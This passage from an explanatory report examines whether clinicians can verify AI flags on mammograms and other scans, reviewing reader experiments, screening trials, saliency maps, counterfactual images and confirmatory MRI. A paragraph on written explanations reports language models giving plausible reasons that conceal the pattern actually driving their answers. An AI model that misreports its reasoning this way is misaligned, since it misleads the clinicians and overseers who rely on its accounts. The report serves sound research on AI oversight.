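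On cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% with the AI. On healthy women it flagged, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these healthy mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked something on it for recall when they read alone, but only two did with the AI, even though the software had placed three marks. The marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10, and perhaps these low scores reassured the readers.

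The fall in sensitivity and the rise in specificity both mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round, which was always the one with AI. The usual interpretation is that readers are good at dismissing false alarms but become less vigilant when the AI marks nothing. But the same changes would appear if readers had simply become more reluctant to recall anyone. The AI round also came second in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), where sensitivity fell from 84% to 78%. A future experiment could avoid this problem by giving half the readers the AI first.

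In the eye-tracking results, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second on the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 0.47 without AI. On the AI's false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations as occurring on the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract does not. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that viewing behaviour did not change when the AI's suggestions were right. The 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain a fall of nearly half in sensitivity, although AuntMinnieEurope's commentary *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* treats the reduced search as the explanation for the missed cancers. More likely, many readers looked at the cancer and decided not to recall the woman, partly because the AI had not marked it.

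Other experiments have found that AI helps. The same commentary describes a study, published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the cancer detection rate of breast specialists. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, which also used eye tracking, 12 breast radiologists were more accurate with AI. These results are compatible with those showing harm, because the average effect of following a tool depends on how often it is right. In the UK experiment, the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms, far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

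Radiologists in routine practice catch some of the cancers that AI misses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, the German study that Vara relies on. Radiologists referred the mammograms of 8,032 women for further discussion even though the software had tagged them as normal. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. Among all the women screened with AI, they found one cancer for every seven recalls.

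### Rare targets, gorillas and short looks

About 0.4% of women screened for breast cancer in North America have it, according to an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who worked on the half-second experiments (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). People miss more targets when targets are rare. They stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. Wolfe points out that even if AI removed half of the mammograms as clearly normal, cancer would still be present in only 0.8% of the rest.

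Rarity also makes it harder for clinicians to review flags. If 11 out of 12 flags are false, a clinician will usually be right to reject one, and will learn to expect the next one to be false too. Looking at the marked spot can correct that expectation when the finding is visible, but when the signal is imperceptible, the true flag looks the same as the false ones.

People can also fail to notice something obvious while they are looking for something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung CT scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan, and 83% of the radiologists missed it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.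 AI can help with this kind of error, because anyone would see the gorilla once it was marked.

Time pressure makes such errors more likely. *Why we still miss breast cancers* lists it among the causes of missed findings, along with tiredness, multitasking and phone interruptions. In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag. If a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software considered highly suspicious, an alert showed a suggested location, and these cases took 99 seconds. The extra minute is useful if there is something to find, but it would achieve little if the software is responding to a signal that the reader cannot use.

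Clinicians may also lose skills that they stop practising. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing those done before the centres introduced AI with those done after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and it concerned growths that doctors can see.

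Radiologists who rely on AI might get worse at noticing visible signs, such as a slightly widened pancreatic duct, that sometimes accompany a signal they cannot see. Those signs are among the few independent clues they have for checking the AI's output. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

### When the AI is right but readers cannot confirm it

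Several European screening programmes send suspicious mammograms to a consensus meeting, where radiologists decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues) reports how such meetings treated flags from radiologists and from an AI tool. Two radiologists and the AI tool each read the mammograms of 54,991 Swedish women, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to the meeting.

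| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Clinicians at the meetings dismissed more than 95% of the flags that came from the AI alone. They recalled three times as many women after a single radiologist's flag as after an AI-only flag, yet found half as many cancers among them. This suggests they required stronger evidence from the AI than from a colleague. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, the pattern was similar for invasive cancers alone, which were found in 13% of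 recalls after an AI-only flag and about 3% after a single radiologist's flag.

The radiologists at the meetings, however, evidently picked out AI flags for which they could see a reason. If they had chosen at random, the 1,800 women they dismissed would also have had a cancer rate of 22%, or about 400 more cancers, when the meetings found only 235 across all five groups. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers acknowledge radiologists may not have distrusted the AI at all, and that the dismissed mammograms may have contained "image signs that are less obvious for a radiologist". The researchers plan to count how many of the dismissed women later developed cancer.

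*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. The women had more than three years of follow-up, so the study could count cancers diagnosed after screening. One arm used the recall decisions of the two original readers. In the other, an AI tool from Google replaced the second reader. Where the centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers reviewed the case and made the final decision. Twenty-two readers arbitrated 8,732 cases.

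Before arbitration, the arm with AI had flagged 32.4% of the women whose cancers appeared between screenings and 34.0% of those whose cancers appeared at the next screening three years later. Two human readers had flagged 15.4% and 12.8%. After arbitration, only 8.8% and 8.1% of these women were still flagged in the AI arm, so it had lost almost all of its advantage.

Comparing the rates before and after arbitration shows how well the arbitrators separated correct flags from incorrect ones. The table gives the share of flagged women they cleared.

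| | Healthy women | Women whose cancer appeared later | Women whose cancer the original screening had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 60% | 59% | 7% |
| One human reader and AI | 73% | 75% | 7% |

The arbitrators kept nearly all the flags on cancers that the original screening had found, partly because this group included only cancers that human readers could recognise. For cancers that appeared later, the arbitrators dismissed correct flags about as often as false alarms, as a reviewer choosing at random would. Only 124 women with later cancers had a flag in the AI arm, and 51 in the other, so the arbitrators may have had a modest ability to tell correct flags from false alarms that could not be detected in such small groups.

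Distrust of AI cannot be the main explanation, because the same thing happened in both arms. The arbitrators were no better at recognising these later cancers when a human reader had flagged them than when AI had.

Some of the AI's correct flags were correct only by luck. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 cancers it had flagged. In 84 of these cases, independent experts had recorded where the cancer was or where it later appeared. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84, so the arbitrators had good reason to reject what they were shown. But in 24 others, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still overruled it.

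Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. Readers may have compared these with the current ones and seen no change, which is normally reassuring. The software also tended to place extra marks in the wrong areas. Finally, readers may have been unable to see why the AI recommended a recall.

A fair assessment of the arbitrators should count their correct decisions as well as the cancers they dismissed. They correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it would have recalled. Recalling everyone the AI flagged would find more cancers early, but would also put thousands of healthy women through needless tests.

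Many of the cancers that appear between screenings do seem to be invisible on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with such cancers and found no sign of cancer in 82 cases. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes a proposal in which a high enough AI score would help a reader decide whether to offer extra screening, even when the mammogram shows nothing suspicious.

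Readers do much better when an AI flag points to something they had overlooked but can see. In PRAIM, radiologists who had already cleared a mammogram saw 2,233 alerts, accepted 1,077 of them, and eventually found 204 cancers. Another German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), added AI to the usual two radiologists. The consensus meeting reviewed 861 additional women whom only the AI had flagged and recalled 149 of them, ten of whom had cancer. The radiologists could describe all ten cancers on the mammogram, as dense areas, distorted tissue or specks of calcium. AI can therefore direct attention to visible signs, though any cancers without such signs would probably have been among the 712 women the meeting did not recall.

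### How much weight radiologists give to AI

A clinician can treat an AI output as one piece of evidence and combine it with others, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested how well 227 radiologists do this with chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

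The study found that the radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and wrongly treated those predictions as independent of their own reading of the same image.

The second mistake, counting the same evidence twice, is easy to make. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A faint shadow on the X-ray triples those odds in the radiologist's judgment, and an AI flag multiplies them by nine. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 27 to 9, a 75% chance. But if the AI flag already fully reflects the same shadow, the radiologist's impression adds nothing, and the odds are 9 to 9, a 50% chance.

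When an AI flags a signal that radiologists can't see, they may give too much weight to a normal-looking scan and wrongly conclude that the patient is fine. In the study of REDMOD, the pancreas model, the two radiologists called 92% of the control scans normal, but they also called 61% of the prediagnostic scans normal. A normal reading should therefore lower the odds of cancer by only about a third. If a REDMOD flag has raised a patient's risk to 4% and the radiologist then sees nothing wrong, the risk is still about 2.7%, assuming the two readings are independent.

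Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist assisted by AI. A hospital should not draw so strong a conclusion from one experiment, especially as Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists detected more cancers when they used AI. But the conclusion is consistent with how easily a reviewer can make an accurate tool's results worse by overriding it.

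Radiologists' trust in a tool also changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) analysed 117,063 scans and followed 389 radiologists at a US hospital system that had introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% in the second.

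The rejection rate may have fallen because clinicians learned that the tool was usually right or because they stopped checking. The hospital's records do not show which, even for this visible condition, where the software shows the suspicious slice and highlights the area. A fall in overrides is therefore poor evidence that oversight is working, and a rise would be too.

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others rejected almost none. If they saw similar patients, the AI would have been wrong about equally often for each of them, so at least some must have been rejecting too many findings or too few.

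Clinicians outside radiology also leave many alerts without follow-up. In the US and Taiwanese electrocardiogram trials, about half of the flagged patients received none.

### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence that radiologists and AI can work well together comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported its final results in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

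| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, as a share of all cancers found by the end of follow-up | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The number of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI-supported screening, but this difference was not significant (the confidence interval ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase). The trial mainly aimed to show that AI-supported screening did not lead to meaningfully more interval cancers, and it succeeded.

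The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because most of the extra cancers detected with AI would probably not have appeared within the two years of follow-up. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists detected 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 compared with 93. Some of the extra cancers would have grown and caused harm later, so finding them early could help, but others might never have caused any trouble.

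These are good results for AI-supported screening as a whole, and they matter more than reader experiments in which researchers choose the AI's mistakes. But they do not show that radiologists can check outputs based on signals they cannot see. The detection software marked suspicious areas, and a radiologist decided whether each woman needed more tests. If the software had also flagged some cancers that no radiologist could see, and the radiologists had dismissed every one, those women would have gone home with a normal result, and any cancer that appeared within two years would have counted as an interval cancer. The trial could still have produced the same results if AI helped radiologists find enough of the visible cancers.

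The trial also did not separate the ways in which AI might have helped. The marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to cancers they would have overlooked, or the risk scores may have made them look harder at the right mammograms. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is now studying how AI affects the radiologists' performance. They are running the same software on the mammograms of the women screened without it, to compare how radiologists read high-risk and low-risk cases with and without AI.

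### A trial of the review itself

To find out whether clinicians can judge flags that they can't confirm by eye, researchers would have to record the clinicians' decisions without letting them determine who has further tests. They could start with women whose mammograms two radiologists have cleared but an AI tool has flagged. A panel of clinicians would review each flag, with access to the woman's history and earlier mammograms, and record whether they would recall her. Every flagged woman would then have the same confirmatory test, such as an MRI, whatever the panel decided. The researchers would also follow the women for several years, in case the test missed a cancer.

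If the panel can tell right flags from wrong ones, cancer should be more common among the women it wanted to recall than among the other flagged women. Suppose 50 of 1,000 flagged women turn out to have cancer, and the panel would have recalled 200 of the 1,000. A panel that chose at random would include about ten of the 50 on average. If the actual panel's 200 included 17 or more, chance would be an unlikely explanation.

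A second stage could measure how the panel's decisions affect patients. The researchers would randomly assign flagged women either to have the test only if the panel recommended it or to have it regardless. Comparing the two groups would show how many cancer diagnoses the panel's dismissals delayed and how many women they spared an unnecessary test.

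## Do explanations let clinicians check what they cannot see?

Many imaging tools provide an explanation with their output, most often a saliency map. If the explanation showed why a tool had flagged a normal-looking scan, clinicians might have better grounds for accepting or rejecting the flag.

### How a saliency map works

Grad-CAM is the most common way to make a saliency map in studies with clinicians. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found it in 20 of the 51 studies they reviewed. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, set out the calculation for a network that reads chest X-rays. The network reduces each X-ray to a grid of 10 by 10 cells and computes 1,024 numbers for each cell, which measure how strongly various patterns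 are present there. To score the X-ray for pneumonia, it multiplies each number by a weight it has learned for pneumonia. The sum for one cell is that cell's contribution, and the contributions add up to the score in a simple way:

score = average of the 100 contributions + a constant

Grad-CAM calculates the weights from how much the score would change if each number changed slightly. It sets negative contributions to zero, turns the rest into colours and stretches the grid over the X-ray. The brightest areas raised the score most.

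For this kind of network, the map shows how much each part of the X-ray contributed to the score, so it isn't an independent check on that score. If the network gives a high score to a pneumonia that does not exist, some part of the X-ray must have contributed strongly, and the map will be bright there, just as it would be for a real pneumonia.

A heat map can still help when it highlights something visible. A radiologist may find a nodule under the bright area, or notice that the brightest spot is a label in the corner of the film. But Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, point out that a map shows which area influenced a prediction but usually not which feature of it mattered, such as texture, shape or size. A map for a pancreas model might colour part of a pancreas that a radiologist had already called normal.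 That part would still look normal, and the radiologist would learn only that something in it raised the score, not what it was or how a healthy pancreas would differ.

### Tests that saliency maps have failed

Researchers have doubted these maps for years, even for visible findings. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on chest X-rays showing pneumonia or a collapsed lung. They measured how well the maps overlapped with areas that experts had marked. They compared this with the overlap from an average of the experts' marks on other patients, which gave the same map for every patient regardless of the X-ray. On pneumonia, this fixed map overlapped better than the maps from seven of the eight methods.

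They then replaced the model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. Random weights contain no information about disease, so a map based on what the model had learned should change completely. Five of the eight methods failed this test on collapsed lungs, and two failed it on pneumonia. XRAI, the method with the best overlap, failed on both. It evidently drew neat outlines around parts of the picture whether or not the model had learned anything. Most methods also gave rather different maps for two separately trained copies of the same model.

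Radiologists have complained about the maps too. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed the maps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They found the highlighted areas "very broad and generic" and often in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust.

In their newer study, Chapagai and colleagues examined the more useful question of whether a map can warn that a particular output is wrong. They trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the randomisation test, so they depended on what the networks had learned, but they were poor at locating findings. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point on the better network's maps fell inside the experts'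 outline 58% of the time, compared with 89% for points marked by radiologists.

To see whether the maps could expose errors, the team measured how far each map was concentrated on the chest and not on the background. They then calculated the AUC of this measure for separating correct flags from false alarms, and did the same for the network's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the threshold. These are the AUCs for the better network, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

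| Test site | Map's concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

The maps for false alarms were usually as well centred on the chest as those for correct flags. In Hanoi the maps carried some information about errors, but a hospital could not have used it, because at the training hospital predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. An error detector built at the training hospital and moved to Hanoi did worse with the maps than without them. Adding the maps to a detector based on confidence raised its AUC by at most 0.011 for either network at any site.

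The study had no human readers, and a radiologist looking at a map might notice things that this one measure leaves out. But a map would help a radiologist less with an imperceptible signal than with the findings in this study, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, which a radiologist can look for in the image beneath the colour.

### Changing the scan until the answer changes

A counterfactual image is a copy of a scan, altered just enough to change the model's output. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses such images of the retina to show how a healthy person's scan would have to look for the model to classify it as diseased. Delavari and colleagues also made counterfactual images when they altered pictures so that their network would score them as more male or more female. Comparing the copy with the original can show what the model responds to as well as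 where it is.

Lang and colleagues make these images with a generator, a second network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers and rebuilds the photograph from the list. Training penalizes the generator if the rebuilt photograph looks different from the original or if the model under study scores it differently, so the list has to capture whatever the model uses. The researchers then raise or lower one number at a time, rebuild the photograph and record how much the model's score changes. They show the edits with the largest effects to a panel that includes clinicians and social scientists.

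One model predicted low haemoglobin, a sign of anaemia, from photographs of the outside of the eye. Its score rose when the blood vessels on the white of the eye became fainter, which fits what doctors know about anaemia. It also rose when the generator added eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected the model was using make-up as a clue to the patient's sex and age. Another model, which predicted high blood sugar, responded to paler eyelid edges. The panel thought this might be a subtle sign of a gland disease that is more common in people with diabetes. A saliency map might have coloured the edge of the eyelid for both models, without showing that one was responding to make-up and the other to what may be a new medical sign.

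The most thorough audit of this kind, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023), examined five programs that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes, including two smartphone apps. For each photograph, an image generator made one version that the program being tested rated more benign and one that it rated more malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared thousands of these images, without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.

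The dermatologists most often noticed that the mole had become darker, and nearly all the programs rated darker moles as more suspicious, as dermatologists do. But the programs also responded to features found in no diagnostic guideline, such as the texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin. Pinker skin made one program's rating more benign and another's more malignant. To check that this effect did not come from the image generator, the researchers used ordinary software to shift the colours of 20,260 real images, and the ratings moved in the same directions. A change of lighting or camera could therefore change a patient's result.

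This is a good way to catch shortcuts before a hospital buys a tool, but it is much less suited to checking one patient's result. Lang and colleagues say their method may not reliably explain why a model gave a particular output.

The altered image may also mislead. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that differences between the original and altered images can come from the generator rather than the model under study, so it proposes a method that does not use a generator. DeGrave and colleagues add that people tend to describe what they already have words for, so they may miss patterns that only the AI uses. Lang and colleagues ran into this problem with some animations, where the experts could see the image change but could not say clearly what was changing or why it might matter.

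If the signal is too faint to see, the original and altered scans might look identical. A program could exaggerate the difference until it became visible, but the clinician would then be studying a generated image and would still have to find the same feature in the patient's own scan.

### Do explanations help clinicians reject wrong outputs?

The best-known experiment on this question is a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause, first in two cases without AI and then in six with it. Half also saw a saliency map with each AI prediction.

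In three of the six AI cases, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so a careful clinician had a chance to notice the problem.

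| | Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no map | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with map | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered accuracy by about 11 points without the maps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference of about 2 points could easily have been chance (the confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the claim that maps make matters worse either. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in arguing that explanations can be counterproductive, but accuracy fell further without them.

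In Ud Din and colleagues' review, explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions or accuracy, 23 found a benefit, though the comparison was sometimes with no AI at all. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The two that found protection used designs meant to make people think twice, and one of these presented the arguments for competing answers. The studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians.

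Two of the better studies in the review suggest that saliency maps add little even when the AI is helpful. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The further gain from the map was not significant. In the other, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM saliency maps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

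More elaborate explanations have not solved the problem. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation. The physicians preferred a box around the finding with a written report, but across the kinds tested, half of them trusted false diagnoses. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports that ten clinicians using AI predictions of whether a patient would need hospital care went along with the AI 86% of the time on average. The researchers concluded that the clinicians relied on it too much, even when it was wrong. The more experienced clinicians complied more, the reverse of what Dratsch and colleagues found with mammograms, though ten people are too few to establish a pattern.

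### When the reason is unfamiliar

Clinicians reject some explanations, usually because the reason given makes no medical sense to them. Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, studied this with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. Their system uses health records, not images, to predict whether a dialysis patient will die within a year or whether a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. It lists the measurements that most influenced each prediction, and clinicians can click on a measurement to see how it has changed over time.

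One kidney doctor, who normally watched albumin and potassium, said that the system's emphasis on sodium and a hormone had "opened up my thinking" and that she would consult the literature. A chief physician distrusted the system when it prioritised cystatin C, a blood protein, because this conflicted with what she knew. Another objected that its written summary listed digestive disease as a risk for a patient whose record showed none. Zhu and colleagues conclude that clinicians learn from a disagreement only if the AI's reason is plausible, and that they dismiss new insights as artefacts when neither standard medical logic nor outside evidence supports them.

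The digestive disease was a plain error, and the clinician was right to object. The cystatin C case is harder to judge, because the study did not test whether the system's emphasis was correct. A clinician who judges reasons by medical plausibility will catch errors like the eyeliner, but will also reject a real sign that researchers have not yet discovered. Before 1990, if software had given a blurred insular ribbon as its reason for suspecting a stroke, a radiologist would have had no medical grounds for believing it. There are no medical grounds at first for believing any imperceptible signal, so clinicians cannot use plausibility to separate the real ones from artefacts.

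In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, clinicians failed to reject reasons that made no sense, perhaps because of the form of the explanations. Zhu and colleagues' system named the measurement, whereas the maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment only coloured an area, so clinicians had to work out for themselves that the model was responding to bone.

Explanations also made clinicians more confident than their results justified. With Zhu and colleagues' system, average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but the researchers could compare it for only eight of the clinicians, and the difference could easily be chance.

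### Explanations in words

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now interpret medical images and explain their answers in writing. A written explanation can name a feature that a saliency map can only locate. But a language model generates its explanations the same way as its answers, one likely word after another, and nothing in that process guarantees that an explanation describes how the model computed the answer.

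Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 by giving general-purpose models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in medical AI. In *What the model knows but does not say*, they report that when someone has tampered with the input to a medical language model, its answer can look ordinary even though its internal state, translated into words by another program, reveals the manipulation. That translation needs checking too because, as they note, it may partly reflect information the translating program already had.

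A model trained to write from radiologists' reports learns their vocabulary, which has no term for a pattern they have never noticed. If the model flags a normal-looking pancreas, its explanation might well be a familiar phrase such as "subtle fullness of the gland". A clinician would look for the fullness, and might either talk themselves into seeing it or reject a correct flag because it wasn't there.

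*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written reasons raised the share of correct AI advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. There was no clear change in the share of wrong advice they overrode, which was 40.0% without reasons and 37.7% with them. If the AI were right 90% of the time, these rates would give a final accuracy of about 67% without reasons and 71% with them. The improvement comes from people accepting more advice, and accepting all of it would give 90%. The paper warns against concluding that the reasons helped people tell good advice from bad.

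Expertise may offer some protection against misleading explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments on skin disease in which explanations, some of them written by language models, made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice but had less effect on experienced physicians. Those physicians could compare the explanation with a visible rash.

### What a checkable explanation would need

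Fok and Weld's maze is still the best model of a useful explanation, because a person who sees the path can trace it without trusting the software. An explanation for a flagged scan would have to lead the clinician to a fact that they could establish without the AI and that is more common when flags are right than when they are wrong.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose an audit showed that a pancreas model responds to fat in the gland. The explanation would be true, and the clinician could confirm it because radiologists can measure the fat with MRI. But if every flagged patient has a fatty pancreas, including those who never develop cancer, confirming the fat would show only that the software measured it correctly. The same limit applies to the interpretable models that Rudin recommends and to the boxes that AsymMirai draws.

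Explanations could help more if false alarms and correct flags tended to have different causes. The tool described at the start produces 108 flags, of which nine are correct. If explanations showed that 50 of the false alarms came from a scanner artefact, the clinician could discard those, and the share of correct flags would rise from 8% to about 16%. In practice, explanations can probably offer no more than this when the signal is imperceptible. They can expose some bad reasons for a flag, but the remaining flags still need other evidence.

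To test whether explanations help radiologists tell correct flags from false alarms, researchers could collect normal-looking scans that a tool had flagged and whose outcomes they knew. They would randomly assign radiologists to see the flag alone, the flag with its real explanation, or the flag with an explanation made for a different patient. Each radiologist would estimate the probability that each flag was correct. The mismatched explanations are needed because any explanation may make people more willing to accept a flag. If acceptance rose from 60% to 75% for correct flags and false alarms alike, the explanation would have made radiologists more trusting but no better at telling the two apart. A useful explanation would widen the gap between their estimates for correct flags and for false alarms, while a mismatched one would not.

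The researchers should plant a shortcut, such as a faint scanner mark, that causes some of the false alarms. This would test whether radiologists recognise a bad reason when the explanation contains one. The study would also have to be large, because even with 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues could not distinguish a small harm from a gain of seven points.

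## Can a second test confirm what no reader can see?

A clinician who cannot tell from the scan whether an AI flag is correct can order a different kind of examination. Doctors in the electrocardiogram trials ordered echocardiograms. For medical images, the best evidence comes from Stockholm, where researchers offered MRI scans to women whose mammograms radiologists had passed as normal but an AI tool had flagged.

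### The ScreenTrustMRI trial

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool, AISmartDensity, which combines the results of three kinds of model into a single score, adjusted for age. One estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years. Another estimates how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, which radiologists call masking. The third looks for signs of a cancer that is already there.

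The researchers ran the tool on the mammograms of 59,354 women at Karolinska University Hospital. It gave a "very high" score to 4,103 women with a normal result, or 6.9%. (*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) later put the group at 4,555 of 59,810, or 7.6%.) About a third of those invited, 1,315 women, agreed to take part. The researchers randomly assigned 663 to have an MRI and 652 to have none. No radiologist had to agree with the AI's flag first, unlike in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, where consensus meetings dismissed nearly all flags from AI alone.

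Of the 663 women, 559 had the scan, and 36 of them turned out to have cancer.

| | Women | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Had an MRI | 559 | 6.4% |
| Had an MRI finding that needed follow-up | 95 | 37.9% |
| Had a biopsy | 71 | 50.7% |

That is about 64 cancers per 1,000 scans. DENSE, a Dutch trial that selected women for MRI because of their extremely dense breasts, found 16.5 per 1,000. The comparison is rough because the trials took place in different countries and at different times, but a fourfold difference is large. Most of the Swedish cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into the surrounding tissue. Their median size was 13 mm, and only three had reached the lymph nodes.

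The final results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. The main outcome was early detection failure, which *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) defines as an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 mm or a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Over 27 months, it occurred in 4.8 of every 1,000 women in the MRI group and 26.1 in the other group. Given the group sizes, that is roughly three women versus 17. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few cases the true reduction could be well above or below fivefold.

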